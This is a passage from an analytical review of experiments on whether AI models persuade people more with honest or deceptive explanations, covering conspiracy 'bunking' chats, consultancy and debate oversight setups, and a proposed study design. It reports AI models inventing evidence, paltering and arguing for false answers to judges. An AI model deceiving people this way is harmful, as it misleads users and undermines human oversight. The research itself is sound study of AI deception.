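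The results for each kind of headline are harder to trust. As printed, honest explanations improved accuracy more on true headlines than on false ones, yet the t-statistic, which normally grows with the size of the change, is much larger for false headlines (15.3 against 6.12). One possible explanation is that the two starting accuracies were swapped. Switching them back would give gains of 21 and 26 points from honest explanations and losses of 21 and 27 from deceptive ones, so the gains and losses would nearly match on each kind of headline. But people in the larger study also started more accurate on false headlines, which counts against this explanation. The averages in the table are the same either way.

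On the same 0–100 scale, honest explanations in the larger study moved ratings by about 12 points on average, and deceptive ones by about 20. The conclusion changed mainly because the effect of honest explanations was half what it had been in the earlier study, while the effect of deceptive ones was only slightly smaller. MIT Media Lab lists the earlier study beside the CHI paper on the project's web page, but neither the CHI paper nor the 2024 preprint cites it.

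Starting beliefs explain part of the change. Average starting accuracy was about 66% in the larger study, which left honest explanations less room to improve accuracy. If both kinds of explanation had been as strong in log-odds as before, the higher starting accuracy would have produced a deceptive advantage of about 4 points, but the actual advantage was nearly 9. The smaller sample and the different set of headlines (14 instead of 28) could account for some of the rest.

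The change of outcome measure from accuracy to absolute change probably matters less, since few people in the larger study seem to have moved against the AI. The model may also have changed, since the CHI paper names "davinci-2" and the earlier one names "davinci". But a better model might be expected to strengthen both deceptive and honest explanations, and both became weaker.

A more promising reason for the difference is that everyone in the larger study saw both honest and deceptive explanations. The researchers describe the earlier study as between-subjects, which implies that each person saw only one kind. Someone who catches the AI in an obvious falsehood may distrust its honest explanations too, whereas someone who sees only honest ones has less reason to become suspicious. Mixing could also make the deceptive explanations more persuasive, since the honest ones make the AI look more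 reliable. These effects would fit a large drop in honest persuasion and a small one in deceptive persuasion. If the data files record the order in which each person saw the headlines, an analyst could check whether honest explanations lost influence after a participant had read an easily recognised deceptive one.

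## Experiments that give both sides the same starting point

Recalculating published averages can only estimate what would have happened if honest and deceptive explanations had equal room to have an effect. Some researchers have instead designed experiments in which both start from about the same baseline. In these experiments, the headline study's large deceptive advantage mostly disappears, though each design leaves some other difference between the honest and deceptive conditions.

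### Conspiracy theories that people are unsure about

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. (The paper is a longer, revised version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.) An AI condensed each description into a one-sentence claim, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with an AI that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). After the chat, which typically lasted about five minutes, participants rated the claim again.

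Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o. The prompts in both studies allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| | Bunking | Debunking | Bunking's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 1.53 (−0.95 to 4.01) |
| Study 2 (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | −0.97 (−3.59 to 1.65) |

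Neither difference is significant, and the intervals are fairly narrow. On a 100-point scale, the advantage of deceptive explanations in the headline study would be about 7 points for false headlines and 10 for true ones, well outside both intervals. Combining the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, puts bunking ahead by about 0.3 points, with an interval from roughly −1.5 to 2.

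The average starting belief in Study 1 was 55, so the deceptive side, bunking, unusually had slightly less room (45 points) than debunking (55 points). If both AIs had shifted beliefs by equal steps of log-odds, debunking would have looked stronger by about 0.7 points. Correcting for this raises bunking's lead to a little over 2 points, which is still less than two standard errors.

After the second rating, everyone in the bunking group learned that the AI might have used false information, and a new AI chat corrected its false claims. In Study 1, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This fall was larger than the 13.6-point rise from bunking, but the difference doesn't show that the truth is more persuasive. Belief was at about 69 before the correction, so it could fall by 69 points, whereas bunking could raise it by only 45. People had also just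 found out that the first AI had misled them.

The design does not separate the effect of an argument's truth from the effect of its direction. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false and only 2% true, so the honest AI almost always argued against the theory and the deceptive AI almost always argued for it. Suppose that, whether or not a claim is true, an AI can raise people's belief in it by 5 points more than it can lower it. The 1.5-point lead for bunking in Study 1 would then conceal a 3.5-point advantage for honest arguments. If belief is instead easier to lower than to raise, the lead understates the deceptive advantage. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so, as Costello and colleagues note, debunking challenged their judgment while bunking affirmed it.

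### Why debunking produced more large shifts

Costello and colleagues found one clear difference in favour of the honest AI. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved 7% that far (p < 0.001). The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. They suggest that bunking convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, whereas debunking persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon their theory more fully.

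The entry screen still left the debunking AI with a better chance of producing such shifts than the bunking AI. A participant had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. Starting beliefs averaged 55, and the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. If starting beliefs roughly followed a bell curve, a third of participants started too high to rise by 40 points, and only about a tenth started too low to fall by 40. Among participants with enough room, the rates of such shifts would be about 10% for bunking and 18% for debunking.

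Compression widens the gap further. For a person who starts at 55, rising 40 points to 95 takes a shift of 2.7 in log-odds, while falling 40 points to 15 takes a shift of only 1.9. Suppose both AIs shifted people's log-odds by the same average amount, with the same bell-shaped spread. If 16% of the debunking group fell by at least 40 points, about 10% of the bunking group would rise by at least that much. Unequal room and compression would then explain about 6 of the 9 percentage points between the groups, and the other 3 could be due to chance. The exact split depends on the shapes of the two distributions, which the individual ratings would show.

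The researchers report that their main estimates barely change under other entry thresholds, but they do not say in the main text whether this is also true of the large shifts. A simple check would compare bunking among people who started at 45 with debunking among people who started at 55, since both groups have 55 points of room. One participant in Study 2 went from 49 to 99 on a theory about chemtrails. Someone who started at 61 could not have risen by 50 points, however convincing the AI was.

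However, limited room to rise on the scale does not explain the whole pattern. If the top of the scale had only cut large rises short, the average rise would have been smaller than the average fall. The averages were about equal because bunking produced more of the small shifts. Bunking may therefore move more people a little, even if the difference in large shifts is weaker evidence than it seems for the power of the truth.

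### Questions with two possible answers

Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do have run a similar comparison for a different purpose. In a setup called consultancy, an adviser argues for one of two answers, and a judge who doesn't know which is right chooses between them. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer about half the time. If unaided judges would be right half the time, honest advisers could raise judges' accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, and deceptive advisers could lower it by the same amount. Both also argue for an answer, so neither is always telling people to disbelieve something.

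Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories that only the adviser could read. The adviser could support an answer with quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judges had little information beforehand, and in 91% of the debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Judges chose the right answer 74% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-4 argued for it, but they chose the wrong answer only 13% of the time when GPT-4 argued for that one, much less often than by guessing. GPT-4's deceptive arguments pushed people away from its answer, so honest arguments would keep their advantage on any scale that preserves order. Human advisers were better at deception, but judges still chose their wrong answers only 40% of the time.

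Other teams give only overall accuracy, but that is enough to compare raw changes. Let B be accuracy without advice, H accuracy with honest advisers and D accuracy with deceptive ones. If half the advisers are honest, then

(H − B) − (B − D) = 2 × ((H + D)/2 − B)

The left side is the gain from honest advice minus the loss from deceptive advice, and the right side is twice the change in overall accuracy. If overall accuracy rises when half the advice is deceptive, honest advice must have had the larger effect.

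Three other consultancy experiments with human judges give the figures needed:

- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories, with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. For each turn the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second model picked the most persuasive.
- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19.
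- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific developments that few laypeople follow, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Claude Opus 4.5 advised 80 judges.

| Experiment | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with one adviser | Honest effect minus deceptive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | about +60 points |
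| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 50% | 74% | about +48 |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | +36 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% | 60.0% | −2.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.25% | 48.75% | −5.0 |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the accuracy without advice comes from a separate run with fewer questions.

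Honest advisers have a large lead in the experiments with stories but none in those with real-world claims. The verified quotes are a likely reason. An adviser who defends the wrong answer has to work around a text that contradicts it, and the judge can ask for evidence. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when advisers could not quote the text, because a deceptive adviser could then lie more easily. The newest experiment also had a far more capable adviser than the 2023 one, so the quotes may not explain the whole difference.

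The two small deceptive leads are weak evidence of a deceptive advantage. The lead in Carro and colleagues' experiment has a standard error of about 15 points. Of the 41 judges who started with the right answer, 18 switched to the wrong one, and of the 39 who started with the wrong answer, 16 switched to the right one. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges started at 61%, and from there equally strong arguments would give the deceptive side a small lead through compression alone.

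#### What consultancy leaves unequal

Judges in these experiments often have reason to look for signs of lying, because they know the adviser has an even chance of being wrong. Most chatbot users don't look for such signs. The adviser's training may also favour one side. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at deception partly because developers train such models to be helpful and honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse, and treats a version that doesn't force the adviser to argue for false answers as a cleaner baseline. That version removes the handicap, but the adviser is then wrong only by mistake, so honest and deceptive advice no longer cover the same questions.

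Matching the starting points also doesn't prevent a ceiling effect. Khan and colleagues found that when they selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because advisers with the wrong answer improved more than advisers with the right one. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, describes the pattern as judges agreeing more with stronger consultants. If honest advisers already win 90% of the time, they can gain only 10 points, while deceptive advisers at 40% can gain 60. This limit may explain part of the apparent difference in improvement.

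#### Debates

In a debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and the judge hears both. Because both try to persuade the same judge, the change in the judge's accuracy shows directly which side was stronger. Khan and colleagues report 88% accuracy after AI debates, compared with 60% unaided. Michael and colleagues found 84% accuracy with human debaters and 78% with GPT-4 debaters.

The honest side also won in an experiment by Carro and colleagues that used no hidden text. Accuracy among the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028): 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it, while 4 of the 38 who started with the right one abandoned it. But debaters can expose each other's errors, so a debate measures how well an honest argument does against a deceptive one, not how persuasive either would be alone. A chatbot user who reads one explanation is in the same position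 as a judge in a consultancy, who hears from only one side.

### An adviser who always disagrees

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) equalised the room for persuasion in another way. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

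On the last question, the AI always argued against the student's answer. The researchers chose at random whether to use a question the student had got right or one they had got wrong, then picked the least confident answer of that kind. So honest and deceptive arguments both had to change the student's mind. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 21%. If they were about equally unsure of their right and wrong answers, both kinds of argument had about 60 points of room to move them on a 100-point scale.

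The AI persuaded students in 82% of the conversations where it argued for a false answer and 76% of those where it argued for a true one (p = 0.46). Confidence moved towards its side by 37 points when the answer was false and 29 when it was true (p = 0.22). In the statistical model, confidence moved 7.7 points further for false answers, with an interval from about −5 to 20. The experiment therefore can't exclude an advantage for deception as large as the one in the headline study, but it provides no good evidence for one.

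Confidence seems to matter more than truth when people are unsure, but truth may matter more when they are sure. Students had been very confident about the first four questions, averaging 91%. In the first conversation, before the AI had any track record, it persuaded 81% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 61% when it was wrong (p = 0.083). Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only among people who were already very confident, so an experiment limited to undecided people would miss it.

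The two sides still differed in two ways. The honest AI argued about questions the student had got wrong, while the deceptive AI argued about questions the student had got right. Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88% in a pretest, so the honest AI probably also spent more of its time on counterintuitive questions. The researchers' statistical models allow for differences between questions, which should reduce this second problem.

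The students had also seen the AI being right or wrong in four earlier conversations and had learned the correct answer after each. When it had been right every time, it won 95% of the final conversations, and 96% of those where it argued for a false answer. Any difference between honest and deceptive arguments would be hard to see at rates so close to the maximum. When it had been wrong every time, it still won 61% of the final conversations.

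### Invented claims and reversed wording

Researchers can also equalise starting beliefs by asking about things that participants cannot know. The science fiction stories do this, as do forecasts like those in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. An experimenter could go further by inventing a town or company and deciding by coin toss which claims about it are true. Participants would have no prior opinion about these claims, and the same claim could be true for one participant and false for another.

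Using a coin toss to decide which invented claim is true has a drawback, because the true claim then has no better evidence than the false one. In ordinary life, honest explanations may have an advantage because real facts support each other and lies eventually conflict with them. An experiment with invented claims removes that advantage along with the difference in starting beliefs. The stories are a good compromise because the text makes one answer true and supplies evidence for it, but the judge starts out knowing nothing about it. Forecasts are less suitable because an honest explanation of an uncertain event is still a guess.

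Other experiments balance the wording. Carro and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one of similar length and detail. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Its false partner is that the country funded exploratory research into such flights and then concluded that they weren't viable. Both sound like ordinary history, and neither simply denies the other. But the matching depends on judgment, and no subject experts checked the statements.

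A researcher who uses single claims can write each one in two forms, such as "the government hid the test results" and "the government did not hide the test results", and have half the participants rate each form. Any tendency to agree with whatever statement they read then helps honest and deceptive explanations equally. Reversed wording would improve the conspiracy experiments, but the theories would still be false, and accusing a government of a plot may be easier or harder than defending it.

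Replacing a true claim with its negation doesn't change how far an explanation can shift someone's belief, because someone who is 80% sure of the claim should be 20% sure of its negation.

### Matching and adjusting after the fact

When starting beliefs about the claims are uneven, some researchers try to equalise them in the analysis. They may compare only people who gave the same first rating, or fit a regression that adjusts for that rating. The result can be badly wrong if they adjust for the wrong starting value.

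The statistician Frederic Lord described this problem, now known as Lord's paradox, in 1967 with an example about a university's dining halls. Over a year, the average weight of the male students doesn't change, nor does the average weight of the female students. One statistician compares the average changes and concludes that the diet did not affect men and women differently. Another adjusts for starting weight and concludes that men gained more than women who began at the same weight. Both calculations are correct. When a man and a woman start at the same weight, he is usually light for a man and she is usually heavy for a woman, so each tends to move back towards the average of their own group.

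The same thing happens if an analyst compares honest and deceptive explanations at equal levels of initial agreement with the AI. Suppose people believe a set of true claims at 80% on average, so they start at 80% agreement with honest verdicts and 20% with deceptive ones. Suppose also that neither kind of explanation has any effect, and that people's second ratings drift halfway back to the average for that kind of verdict. People who start at 50% agreement will then end at 65% if the verdict is honest and 35% if it is deceptive. The analyst would wrongly find a 30-point advantage for honest explanations. Comparing average changes would correctly show no advantage.

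Researchers can safely adjust for initial belief in the claim itself if they assign explanations at random after the first rating. As in the headline study, however, the adjustment doesn't give an honest explanation more room to change that belief.

Selecting people who start near the midpoint gives both kinds of explanation equal room to change ratings, but regression to the mean then usually makes honest explanations look more persuasive. For example, people who rate a true claim at 50% when most others rate it at 70% will tend to rate it higher the second time, whatever the AI argues. An experimenter can reduce the problem by using one rating to select people and a second, taken before the explanation, as the baseline. Picking claims that most people rate near the midpoint is better still, because ratings then have no particular direction in which to drift.

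### What control groups add

Researchers can measure this drift with a control group that receives no persuasion. Costello and colleagues left one out of their bunking experiments because earlier work had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something else. That was reasonable for showing that both AIs changed beliefs, but a small drift matters more when comparing them. If people would have become 1 point more sceptical anyway, the real effects in Study 1 would be 14.6 points for bunking and 11.1 for debunking, and bunking's lead would grow from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

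Jones and colleagues used a formula instead of a control group. They assumed that a person with confidence c in their first answer, from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. Someone completely unsure would switch half the time, and someone certain would never switch. The average probability for the final questions was 40%. At any given confidence, the formula gives the same probability for right and wrong answers. If a second look at a question helps people find the truth, they would correct mistakes more often than they would abandon right answers, and this improvement would be mistaken for an effect of the honest AI.

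Using more than one control group can help separate the causes of a change in belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers randomly assigned people to a debunking chat, an AI chat on an unrelated topic or a fixed list of known facts. Debunking lowered belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list. The list alone therefore accounted for only about 1 point, and most of the effect came from the conversation.

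Costello, Rabb and colleagues also used the control group to test whether starting belief changes the effect. In the Kirk experiment, debunking worked better on stronger believers. Someone who started 20 points higher fell about 3 points further, relative to the control group. Drift back from extreme ratings shouldn't produce this pattern alone, because people in the control group would drift too, but it could arise because stronger believers had more room to fall. The smaller Trump experiment found no clear relationship between starting belief and the effect.

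The most useful group to add when comparing honest with deceptive explanations is one that sees only the AI's verdict. In the headline study, participants who saw only the verdict still showed much of the deceptive advantage on true headlines.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a line stating which answer the AI assistant considered correct. Full conversations were much more persuasive than these hints. Hints for true answers were also no more persuasive than hints for false ones, even though participants were highly confident about the final question in that experiment. If confident people resisted false answers because they knew better, they should have resisted false hints too. This suggests that the advantage for true answers in conversations came from the arguments.

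### A design that separates truth from direction

A better experiment would use both true and false claims and have the AI argue each one in both directions:

| | AI argues that the claim is true | AI argues that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Honest | Deceptive |
| False claim | Deceptive | Honest |

Let δ be the advantage, in points, of deceptive explanations, and u the advantage of arguing upwards. On false claims, the deceptive AI argues upwards, so its lead over the honest AI is δ + u. On true claims, it argues downwards, so its lead is δ − u. The average of the two leads is δ, and half the difference between them is u. The conspiracy experiments measured only δ + u, so they can't separate the effect of deception from the effect of direction.

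The crossing is not enough by itself, since Danry and colleagues also used all four combinations. The claims need to start in the right place as well. The experiment could run as follows:

1. **Choose the claims.** A separate group rates several hundred plausible but unfamiliar claims. The researchers keep equal numbers of true and false ones with average ratings between 45 and 55, and drop any that split people into firm believers and firm disbelievers.
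2. **Write the explanations.** One model writes several explanations in each direction for every claim, under the same instructions and length limit, so that no single text decides the result for a claim.
3. **Assign people at random.** Each participant rates one claim, then sees an honest explanation, a deceptive explanation, a correct label, a wrong label or nothing, and rates the claim again. Using one claim per person prevents an obvious falsehood from affecting trust in later explanations.
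4. **Fix the analysis in advance.** The main outcome is δ in raw points, after subtracting the drift in the group that saw nothing. With starting beliefs near 50, log-odds change and share of room should give nearly the same answer, and a disagreement between them would be a warning that individual starting beliefs are too spread out.

Individual changes in Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 1,500 people across the four groups who read explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point deceptive advantage, which is less than half the advantage the headline study suggests. It would need more people for the control groups, and more again if deception works better for some claims than others. A few dozen claims of each kind would be a sensible minimum.

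The researchers could also add true and false claims that start near 30 and near 70, both to test for compression and to see whether a result from undecided people holds for people with firmer opinions. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does.

No published experiment seems to have combined all these features. Jones and colleagues come closest, with true and false answers, random assignment and a label-only condition. But their first two experiments used low-confidence final questions without bare hints, and their third used bare hints with a high-confidence final question. None of the three had a group that simply answered again. The headline study has the crossed design and the labels but not the matched starting beliefs, so repeating it with claims that people rate near the midpoint would supply most of what is missing.

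## Other differences between honest and deceptive explanations

Matching people's starting beliefs removes only one difference between honest and deceptive explanations. A deceptive AI can still invent evidence, tell people more that is new to them, or write better. Any of these can create a gap in persuasiveness. They can also cancel each other out, so an experiment that finds no gap doesn't show that truth has no effect on persuasion.

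### Freedom to invent evidence

In the first two conspiracy experiments, the AI was free to lie, and bunking and debunking moved beliefs by similar amounts. In Study 3, which had 818 participants, Costello and colleagues again used the standard GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was bunking or debunking. Bunking then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0.

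To check whether the AI had followed the instruction, the researchers had a second AI with web access rate the first AI's factual claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

| | Average accuracy, bunking | Average accuracy, debunking | False claims, bunking | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (retrained GPT-4o, free to lie) | 65.0 | 77.2 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
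| Study 2 (standard GPT-4o, free to lie) | 67.5 | 87.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3 (standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only) | 85.6 | 89.9 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The debunking AI also made false claims when it was free to, so an explanation can argue for the correct verdict and still contain invented evidence. But the instruction weakened the bunking AI much more. This suggests a different reading of the near-equality in Studies 1 and 2, which may be that the honest side had better evidence and the deceptive side made up for that by inventing some.

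However, the AI did not need to make things up to raise belief. In the most accurate quarter of bunking chats, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The Study 1 increase is almost the same as the average for all bunking chats in that study. Costello and colleagues attribute these increases to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. But chats were not randomised by accuracy, and theories that an AI can support with accurate claims may be more believable to begin with.

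### When the AI declines to deceive

Part of the gap in Study 3 arose because the AI sometimes did not argue for the theory at all. The earlier version of the paper, whose averages are slightly different (4.8 points for bunking and 11.2 for debunking), contains the figures needed to separate this part. There, Costello and colleagues report that the AI complied in about 85% of bunking chats. In the other 15%, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.8, belief must have risen by about 8.1 points in the chats where the AI complied:

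0.854 × 8.1 − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8

Debunking led bunking by 6.4 points across all chats, but by only 3.1 points when only the bunking chats in which the AI followed instructions are counted. About half of the honest advantage came from the AI failing to deceive, and half from it being less persuasive when it did try.

The earlier version describes the bunking effect in compliant chats as 67% smaller than in Study 2 and 58% smaller than in Study 1. These percentages look like the share of the effect that remained, because a rise of 8.1 points is about 68% of the Study 2 effect and 60% of the Study 1 effect.

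Leaving out the non-compliant chats could create a new imbalance, because the AI may have declined mainly when a theory was hard to defend. To address this, Costello and colleagues generated the reply the AI would have given in each debunking chat if they had asked it to bunk, and kept only the chats in which it would have complied. Debunking still led by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 6.1, so the remaining honest advantage could be very small.

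Some of that remainder may also come from the AI not arguing consistently for the theory. The researchers judged compliance from the AI's first reply. In the 60 non-compliant chats they read, the AI often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it presented accurate facts. If it also did this later in some chats that counted as compliant, the bunking effect would have been reduced there too.

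Study 4 used four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The side with the larger effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory, so its results show how willing it was to deceive but provide little evidence of how persuasive its deception would have been.

The comparison for any single model is also imprecise. The four studies had 3,996 participants in total, which leaves about 1,270 for Study 4. If the researchers divided them evenly between models and directions, and individual changes varied as much as in Study 1, the gap for one model would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points.

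### Beliefs and posts

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues also tested whether the chats affected what people would tell others, by having participants write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on the posts, while bunking had little effect. The honest chats therefore had a clear advantage on this measure, though they had no consistent advantage on belief in the same experiment.

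One possible reason is that people hesitate to promote a conspiracy theory in public, even after an AI has made it seem more likely to them. Another is that their posts may have had more room to change in one direction than the other. The entry screen selected people near the middle of the belief scale, but this did not ensure that their posts would start near the middle of the scale used to measure posts. If people who are unsure about a theory already tend to write about it as though it might be true, debunking can change their posts more than bunking can. Comparing effects on sharing therefore requires measuring what people would have posted without any chat.

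### Novelty and agreeableness

Participants in Study 1 rated the AI after the chat. Costello and colleagues found that the bunking AI did better on three of the four ratings:

| Rating | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased rather than unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

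The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. Study 2 showed the same pattern. In Study 1, trust in AI also rose more after bunking than after debunking (0.52 versus 0.37 points on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. A pooled analysis in the same paper appears to show the opposite difference in ratings. This could be a sign error, since the abstract agrees with the separate results for Studies 1 and 2.

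People rated the bunking AI higher for new information and friendly tone, but it did not change beliefs significantly more than the debunking AI. If those qualities make an AI more persuasive, the debunking AI would have needed some other strength to make up the difference, perhaps its more accurate evidence. But people gave these ratings after the chat, and they may simply think better of an AI that tells them their suspicions are right. In that case the ratings reflect how much people enjoyed being agreed with and don't help explain how far their beliefs moved.

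Novelty probably also depends on the topic. Someone who is unsure about a famous conspiracy theory has usually heard the official account already, so an AI debunking the theory repeats much of what they know. If a claim is obscure but true, the honest explanation could easily be more surprising than the deceptive one.

### Weak honest explanations in the headline study

An honest explanation can also do worse than a deceptive one because it is badly written. In the headline study, Danry and colleagues published the text of every explanation and their own judgment of whether it was logically valid. They labeled 14 of the 28 honest explanations and 14 of the 28 deceptive ones invalid, meaning that the reasons given, even if true, would not establish the verdict.

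Some of the honest texts offer hardly any support for their verdicts:

- For a true headline about hate groups receiving pandemic aid, the honest explanation says only that the claim refers to a study of state and city pandemic plans.
- For a true headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand, it says that Newsmax supports Trump and has hired his former campaign manager. The deceptive explanation says that the company is restructuring to cut its costs and debt.
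- For the false headline about Anthony Fauci's Nobel Peace Prize, it says that Barack Obama won the prize in 2009.

Deceptive texts could be just as poor. The one supporting the story of Dick Cheney's execution describes a photograph of a dead man in his underwear who is also wearing an orange shirt and black pants.

The overall balance hides a difference between true and false headlines, which appears when one counts the valid explanations separately:

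| | Valid honest explanations | Valid deceptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines (11) | 6 | 4 |
| True headlines (17) | 8 | 10 |

Validity thus favoured honest explanations on false headlines and deceptive explanations on true ones. The recalculated results had a similar pattern. Deceptive explanations had an advantage on true headlines by every measure, and the result on false headlines was ambiguous. However, the estimated effect of validity is too small to explain this pattern.

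Danry and colleagues report an effect of −0.35 for invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines (p = 0.02), which is an interaction term. According to the regression, a deceptive explanation left belief in a false headline 0.92 points higher than an honest one when both were valid, and 0.57 points higher when both were invalid. The −0.35 is the difference between these gaps. Invalid deceptive explanations left belief in false headlines 0.23 points lower than valid deceptive ones. On true headlines, the same comparison gives a difference of only 0.02.

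For false headlines, four deceptive explanations were valid, compared with six honest ones. If six deceptive explanations had been valid too, their average effect would have grown by only about 0.04 points, slightly increasing the deceptive advantage on false headlines. Equalising validity on true headlines would have changed almost nothing.

Even the 0.23 is doubtful. The researchers say they analyzed only people who saw explanations, but the regression table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone who judged headlines, including those who saw only labels. The averages are also inconsistent with the stated sample. The regression implies a final rating of 2.58 after valid deceptive explanations of false headlines and 2.35 after invalid ones, so the overall average should fall between the two, but people who saw deceptive explanations gave these headlines an average of 2.64. Including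 people who saw only labels would probably make the effect of validity look smaller than it was.

Logical validity is also a poor predictor of what readers find convincing. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would think each deceptive explanation supported its verdict. Higher-scoring explanations changed beliefs more, and explanations of true headlines scored higher on average than those of false headlines. This fits the larger advantage of deceptive explanations on true headlines. But the analysis covers only deceptive explanations, so it doesn't show whether honest ones would have scored lower.

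Bare labels produced part of the deceptive advantage, so weak honest texts can explain only the rest, which was about 0.1 points on true headlines and 0.18 on false ones.

The researchers balanced valid and invalid texts within both the honest and the deceptive explanations. If valid arguments are easier to write for true conclusions, this removed an advantage that honest explanations would normally have.

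### Distrust that builds up during an experiment

Every quiz taker who interacted with Claude received a mixture of honest and deceptive arguments. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by 1.58 percentage points per question (p < 0.001). Compliance with its honest arguments fell by 0.45 points, which could be chance (p = 0.108). DeepSeek's results were similar, with declines of 1.29 and 0.43 points. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed in either direction.

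Over ten questions, a decline like this can change which side is ahead. Suppose Claude's effects on accuracy, which averaged 12.2 points for honest arguments and 15.1 for deceptive ones, shrank at the same rate as compliance. They would then have been:

| | Honest effect | Deceptive effect |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 14.2 points | 22.2 points |
| Tenth question | 10.2 points | 8.0 points |

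The average gap depends partly on how many questions the researchers chose to ask. With three questions, deceptive explanations would have had an advantage of nearly 7 points, while with twenty, honest explanations would have had an advantage of almost 3 points if the trend had continued.

The difference between the two slopes may be partly a ceiling effect. Compliance averaged 89% with honest arguments and 46% with deceptive ones. It fell by 0.45 and 1.58 percentage points per question, respectively, but in log-odds the declines are much closer, at about 0.045 and 0.064. People may have lost trust in everything Claude told them, with compliance falling mainly where it was near the middle of the scale.

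Catching the AI in a falsehood seems to be one cause of the distrust. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the AI argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek. People who have just resisted an argument may be more knowledgeable or stubborn than others, so compliance could fall without any loss of trust. But the same analysis found almost no change with human persuaders (60.0% to 59.1%), so such differences between people are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

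People may also have tired of the AI's style. The researchers used another model to count repetitive turns of phrase in each conversation, and the average was 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for humans. Tiring of the style would reduce the influence of honest arguments too.

Participants in the headline study judged 20 headlines each, twice as many as in the quiz, so distrust had more time to build up. If distrust grew as it did in the quiz, the published averages understate how persuasive deceptive explanations were at first. Showing each person only one kind of explanation would keep deceptive explanations from damaging trust in honest ones, but people who saw many deceptive explanations could still grow suspicious of them.

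### How firmly people hold the same rating

Two people can rate a claim at 50% for different reasons. One has never heard of it, while the other has read the main arguments on both sides and can't decide. An experimenter who matches people on their ratings treats them as equivalent, although the AI's argument may be new only to the first.

An argument strong enough to multiply the odds by 4 should move the newcomer from 50% to 80%. If the second person has already taken part of the argument into account, so that the rest multiplies the odds by only 2, they should move from 50% to 67%. If they have already heard all of it, they should stay at 50%.

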